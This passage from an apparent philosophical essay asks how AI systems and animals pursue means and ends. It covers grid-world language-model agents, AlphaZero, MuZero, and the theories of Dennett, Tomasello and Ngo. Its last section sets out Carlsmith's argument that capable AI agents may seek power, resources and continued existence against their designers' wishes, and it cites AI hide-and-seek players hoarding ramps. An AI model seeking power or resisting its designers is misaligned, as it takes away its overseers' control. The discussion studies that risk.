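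The results suggest that the agent treated the key mostly as a means but was also somewhat drawn to the key itself. Arghal and colleagues think this attraction may come from the model's training text, in which keys tend to go with progress in games. The key would then be rather like a raven's token, except that the model would have acquired the attraction from people's descriptions of keys. Some of the pickups may also have been accidents, because the agent collected the key automatically whenever it crossed the key's square.

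The researchers also looked for plans in the model's internal activity. A decoder correctly predicted the next move 66% of the time from activity just after reasoning, compared with 42% from activity before reasoning and 25% by guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better using activity from before reasoning, but it still got all five moves right only 7% of the time. Reasoning seems to strengthen the model's representation of the next move at the expense of the longer route.

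It is still unclear whether these internal plans control the agent. Changing the activity in one layer at a time, at the places where the researchers had read it, did not alter the agent's moves. Changing every layer at once, either where the model was reading the grid or just before it chose a move, did alter them, but replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is not very different from showing it another grid.

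### Whose end it is

AlphaZero's programmers set its end when they decided how to score a game. A language-model agent's end could come from the instruction, the model's training or the surrounding program. We can often tell which by changing one and leaving the others alone.

If someone changes the instruction to name a different goal square, the agent in the grid should head for the new one straight away, with the same model and the same program. The end it pursues therefore comes from the instruction. Its readiness to follow instructions comes from training, and its interest in keys, which no instruction mentioned, probably does too. The program may supply the persistence. If it restarts the model each time a test fails, until every test passes, the agent as a whole pursues passing tests stubbornly, even if the model would have stopped after its first attempt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly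 observe that the same model can have a very different profile as an agent depending on the tools and program around it.

An end can belong to an agent even if someone else supplied it. The mathematician's end would still be hers if her supervisor had suggested the conjecture. But she would keep it after leaving the supervisor's office, whereas a language model retains nothing of the goal square once its instruction is removed. So it seems most accurate to attribute the end to the whole agent, meaning the model together with its instruction and program, for as long as they run together. The interest in keys, however, belongs to the model and would remain if the model were used in another program.

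### The three tests

No one has run the tests from the two-room maze on most of these systems, so many of the entries below are predictions based on how the systems work. Testing a frozen network is also difficult because it cannot learn from a bad meal. The experimenter has to supply the new fact in some other way, such as by changing the rules, the board or the instruction.

| System | Where any means-end structure is | The outcome loses its value | A link changes | Facts learned apart |
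|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network trained on Stockfish's scores | No search built in | Should fail | Should fail if the rules change | Should fail |
| AlphaZero | Built-in search, with rules supplied | Should pass where the search reaches the end of the game | Should pass within reach of the search | Should pass if the rules contain both facts |
| MuZero | Built-in search, with a learned model | Should fail until retrained | Should fail until retrained | Uncertain |
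| Sokoban network | Search learned in training | Untested | Replans in examples where walls appear or vanish | Untested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, without a written plan | Planned words in internal activity | Untested (it rewrote its line when researchers suppressed the planned word) | Untested | Joins facts, though not in order to act |
| Language-model agent in the grid | Written reasoning, and perhaps internal activity | Untested | Mostly passes: fetches the key in 100% of runs with a door and 17% without | Passes with the key and the door |

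The entry for Claude's joined facts comes from another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". So it was combining two facts, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. The agent in the grid had to combine the instruction's explanation of keys and doors with their locations in the grid. This task is a fairer comparison with the token problem, but it is easier because the model's training included many examples of keys and doors.

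MuZero's results are the odd ones, because it is a planner by any reasonable definition and would still do worse than a rat. Retraining might not help as much as we would expect. Suppose MuZero learned the maze, the foods then changed places, and it had further training only in the two rooms. To choose a door, it would search through predicted rooms. Guei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the hidden state MuZero predicts often drifts away from the one it computes from observation. What it learned in the real room L might therefore not carry over to the room L that it predicts from the start of the maze.

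The language-model agent plans in a much less orderly way, but it can take in a new fact from a single sentence. To test devaluation, researchers could put two goal squares in a grid, one behind a locked door and worth more than the other. Once the agent had set off for the key, they would tell it that the square behind the door was now worth nothing. It should turn towards the other square without collecting the key. If it fetched the key first, they could repeat the test with an unfamiliar object that opened the door, to see whether the agent was still following its old plan or just tended to pick up keys regardless of its plan.

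## One line, several lines or none

The language-model agent in the grid is hard to place on either side of paul_dfr's boundary. It fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, as a planner would, but it sometimes fetched the key even when there was no door, as an animal might if it had come to value the key itself. We can respond to such cases by keeping a single, vague boundary, by drawing several, or by drawing none.

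### One line with a blurred edge

Camp and Shupe's standard is the natural candidate for a single boundary. It requires an agent to pursue something it does not value in itself for the sake of something it does value in itself.

But people tend to start valuing the means as well as the end. After a few months the mathematician may enjoy her reading, just as people who take up tennis for the exercise come to want to win. Taken literally, the standard implies that her reading stops being a means once she likes it, even if she still does it mainly for her proof.

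A defender can reply that people value some things both in themselves and as means, and that breaking the link to the end shows roughly how much they value a thing in each way. Removing the door made the grid agent pick up the key far less often, so most of its tendency to pick up the key depended on the door. Lind's simulated ravens would show no such drop until they had gone unrewarded several times. But the size of the drop depends on the layout as well as the agent, since the same agent picked up useless keys much more often when they lay on one of two equally short paths.

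This boundary also divides actions better than it divides species. A rat can press a lever from habit in one box and for the food in another. The jumping spider *Portia* seems to choose routes by looking ahead but finds the right web signal by trial and error. If a species counted as acting on ends and means whenever its members ever did so, one narrow skill would put a spider in the same group as a mathematician.

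### Several lines

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, arranges minds in a tower. *Darwinian* creatures, at the bottom, behave in ways that natural selection has fixed. *Skinnerian* creatures try out actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. *Popperian* creatures rule out some actions before trying them, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". To do this, they need what Dennett calls an inner environment, which holds a lot of information about the outer one. *Gregorian* creatures, at the top, also use tools and words that others have designed.

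Dennett admits that the scheme is "outrageously oversimplified". For example, it has no floor for the flies in the sugar tube, which got their sugar whatever they did and so learned only that two events go together. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds a floor for such learners and calls them *Humean*. A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates supports this part of the tower. The animals known to learn by trial and error all belonged to groups that could also learn which events go together. Nematode worms could learn which events go together but did not seem to learn by trial and error, even though researchers have studied them very thoroughly.

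Above that level, Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower turns into a network. Animals can become more sophisticated by forming abstract concepts, making maps, copying others or reasoning about causes, and these abilities need not appear in a set order. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to objects of new sizes, but they may have no rich notion of cause. An animal with such a notion could see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch too. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The crows, which are skilled tool users, only repeated actions that had earned them food, whereas two-year-old children solved it.

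Godfrey-Smith's sharpest criticism is that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to be Popperian. If an animal only has to use information from its surroundings to filter its actions, a dog that has learned what a bell means would qualify. Godfrey-Smith reserves the label for animals that assess the consequences of an action internally before taking it. People do this, and some other mammals and birds may too.

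Replying to a different critic in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls his creatures caricatures and describes some that fall between the floors. A rat that gets sick once after eating a new food may avoid that taste from then on. Dennett asks whether this makes the rat Popperian, and decides that it has only a "cheap substitute" for a model, because it relies too heavily on smell and is easy to trick. He suggests that simple Popperian creatures may rank their options by the feelings each one immediately arouses. The computer model in which a lever reminds a rat of its food works in much the same way. Dennett can therefore answer the charge that his floors are too neat, but his answer makes an animal's floor depend on how it chooses, which is what experimenters find hardest to establish.

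In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello draws the lines elsewhere. He classes early vertebrates as *goal-directed* agents, early mammals as *intentional* agents and early apes as *rational* agents, and says early humans could also share goals. All of them work by feedback. Emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* explains that the agent, like a thermostat, compares how things are with how they should be and acts to reduce the difference. According to Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, intentional agents can also change their strategy for reaching a goal. Rational agents have a further level of control that examines their own decisions. An ape might use it to work out why an action that succeeds with most blocks fails with one.

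Tomasello's "goal-directed" is a much weaker term than the psychologists', since it does not require an animal to pass a devaluation test. A fly that compares its heading with a stored direction and turns until they match seems to qualify. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that there is no reason to start the typology with reptiles when many fish and some invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways, and that strict divisions are hard to draw. Tomasello could fairly reply that the typology covers only the ancestors of human beings, but then it can't be used to classify flies.

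*Portia*'s choice of a walkway from its tower shows how far apart these schemes are. The table gives what each seems to imply.

| Scheme | What the spider must do | Does *Portia* qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Camp and Shupe's standard | Head for a walkway because it represents the walkway as leading to prey | Perhaps, if it would stop on learning that the walkway was broken |
| Popperian, on Dennett's easier version | Use information to rule out actions before trying them | Yes |
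| Popperian, on Godfrey-Smith's version | Assess the consequences of actions internally | Unclear, since tracing unbroken paths by eye might be enough |
| Tomasello's intentional agents, by ability | Change strategy to reach a goal | Probably |
| Tomasello's intentional agents, by ancestry | Belong to the line that led from early mammals to people | No |

*Portia* can choose a route in advance, but it may lack trial-and-error learning, the floor on which both Dennett and Godfrey-Smith build. The 2013 review found no reports of spiders learning this way, though researchers may not have looked hard enough. *Portia* does repeat a web signal that gets a response, but Godfrey-Smith does not count adjustments made in the moment as trial-and-error learning, which has to change what the animal does on later occasions.

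### Clean goals and messy goals

Some writers would replace the lines with a scale. *Mind Everywhere* uses the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal in more than one way, and finds this ability in varying degrees in people, other organisms and even groups of cells. But a single scale cannot rank even the simple agents from the two-room maze, since one can pass the devaluation test and fail the swap test while another does the reverse.

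In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, gives a better reason for doubting the lines. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has two separable parts, a goal and an all-purpose engine for achieving goals. The engine includes the system's world model and its ability to reason about means, and it would serve a different goal equally well. In a system with *messy* goal-directedness, apparent goals emerge from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that particular situations set off, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the system are ends, means, beliefs or skills.

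Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can usually work out how to do a new task, and often do it decently on the first try. Yet someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves reaching into it. Rules of thumb can also beat explicit reasoning, as long as conditions stay the same. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who thinks through every trade, but those instincts could fail badly in another market.

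People's values can also affect how well they pursue a means. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably be worse at the job despite trying hard, because horror and pity would get in the way.

Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction between clean and messy systems. Even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own, so we can make any system look messy by describing it in enough detail.

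A system can use means even when its goal is hard to separate from the rest of it. In the two-room maze, we can change how much the planner values food X and leave everything else alone. We can't do this as cleanly with AlphaZero, because its goal is mixed into its estimate of every position, but it can still give up its queen as a means to checkmate. This mixing makes many cases hard to classify, but it doesn't make the distinction between means and ends useless.

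### Subprocesses under control

*Why people are atypical agents* reverses the usual contrast between people and insects by taking simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the standard examples of agents. It argues that people are agents only by extension, as countries and companies are. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "agent". But if a person is like a country, what we call the person's means and ends may really be relations between the person's parts.

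A proposal published in February 2026 develops this idea by replacing means and ends with *managed* and *unmanaged* agency. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, settles on coffee, and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the parent process switches to tea. A fully independent subprocess would keep pushing the agent towards the coffee shop, and might even sabotage the tea. The proposal suggests that minds have therefore developed ways to control their subprocesses, such as limiting what they can consider, monitoring them and shutting them down. Closely managed subprocesses look like instrumental goals, and unmanaged ones like terminal goals. Management comes in many degrees, though cases seem to cluster loosely towards the two extremes.

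This might explain why people often stick with a goal after a better one comes along, since a parent process may not fully control what it has started. But being controlled is different from being a means. Someone with a rash may tightly control the urge to scratch, although scratching was never a means to anything else. The proposal also allows a parent to rely on a subprocess that it trusts but does not control, which could still serve the parent's end.

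The coffee example depends on means. The parent gives up on coffee because coffee is no longer a good way to get caffeine, and it can work this out only if it represents how coffee and caffeine are connected. The proposal may explain how a mind stops pursuing a means, but not how it knows when to stop. Its supporters could reply that the proposal is meant to capture much of the old distinction, but not all.

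### Goals as models

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo questions the idea that a planner assigns a number to each outcome. A *goal-model* is like a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea of a goal-model "inchoate", partly because it is unclear what a world model is. An architect with an ideal cathedral in mind can keep revising a design to bring it closer to that ideal, but may be unable to score every possible cathedral or say what chance of getting one cathedral would be worth a given chance of getting another.

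Ngo also uses Abram Demski's distinction between *control* and *selection*. A rocket fixed on a target uses control: it keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in a given direction. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it and must first select a plan. People may select their plans and then use control to carry them out. Ngo suggests that the standards for selecting come from another control process, in which people keep their lives consistent with ideas about themselves, such as "I'm a good person".

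A commenter asked where these identities come from. The reply was that new identities fit earlier ones and ultimately go back to what the brain once rewarded. In paul_dfr's terms, an identity would then be a target state acquired through a success metric, so goal-models still need both notions.

Another comment describes programs that play games by predicting what a player who went on to win would do next. They play decently, but they have no notion of causality and do not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. Such a program has a goal in some sense, but it does not choose its moves as means to that goal.

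Goal-models therefore offer a different account of ends but leave the question about means mostly unchanged. A fly holding its course uses control, as the rocket does. A student who picks a business degree because of where it leads uses a means, whether the end is a number, a picture of the future or an idea of who they are.

### Planning and the pursuit of power

The choice between these views matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines in detail. Money, influence, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any objective, so a capable agent whose objectives differ from what its designers intended will tend to seek them, even against its designers' wishes. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. In this argument, agents seek power as a means, so the argument applies most directly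 to agents that can use means.

Carlsmith says a system engages in *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, using a model of how actions affect the world to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly. The system need not literally work like this, as long as it comes close enough for us to predict its behaviour as if it did. AlphaZero and MuZero qualify, while thermostats and forest fires do not. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself qualify a language model, because it may not use the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith's argument also requires *strategic awareness*, meaning a model broad enough to represent what gaining power would achieve. AlphaGo, an earlier Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

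Carlsmith observes that we often think of animals as acting on instinct or simple rules instead of explicit plans, and that people may be more like this than we suppose. All complex thought consists of many simple steps, so an animal's behaviour may be built from instincts and still resemble planning a trip. Carlsmith treats this resemblance as a matter of degree and thinks it is unclear how much planning many animal behaviours involve.

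A blurred line is a problem here because the argument depends on quite a strong kind of planning. The system has to seek power in a new situation just because its model lets it recognise that power would serve its objectives there. Carlsmith considers a system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, but plans cleverly to send all the electricity to one of them. It might never consider a plan that involved gaining power for itself. Carlsmith suspects that such a system would be hard to train, since it would have to keep overlooking something that its model could show to be useful. But Carlsmith also names this part of the argument as one of the places where its concepts are most likely to mislead.

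A system that cannot pursue something as a means to an end could still seek power. If having power was correlated with good results in training, the system could come to value power directly, as a raven may come to value a token. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but focuses on power as a means.

One of Carlsmith's examples could be of either kind. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The players earned rewards only for hiding or for finding the hiders, yet the hiders learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith presents this as a simple system discovering that resources are useful, and adds that it is unclear how much planning was involved. Stored value might be enough to explain the behavior, because locking up a ramp would often have come before a successful round.

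Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that does not mention goals. Suppose a system reliably produces a certain result in many complicated situations, and we have reason to think this behaviour will carry over to a new situation. If gaining power would produce the same result there, we should expect the system to gain power. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the behaviour carries over, and it is weaker if training discouraged any power-seeking the trainers could see.

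The phrase "instrumental goal" can hide the difference between these cases. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, and instrumental goals as conditions those ends require. A system could have an instrumental goal in this sense without representing it as a means, much as an ant colony depends on seeds whether or not any ant knows why. Fourie adds that some behaviour that looks instrumental may be an accidental product of training, users and circumstances.

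Experiments could help to tell a planner from a system that values power directly. A planner might seek power the first time it became useful, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so, and should stop once it learned that power no longer served its end. A system that had learned to value power would need a history of reward, but might keep seeking power where it was useless, as the agent in the grid sometimes did with keys. The remedies would differ too, because a planner given an end that power did not serve would have no reason to seek power, while the other system would still seek it after its instructions had changed.
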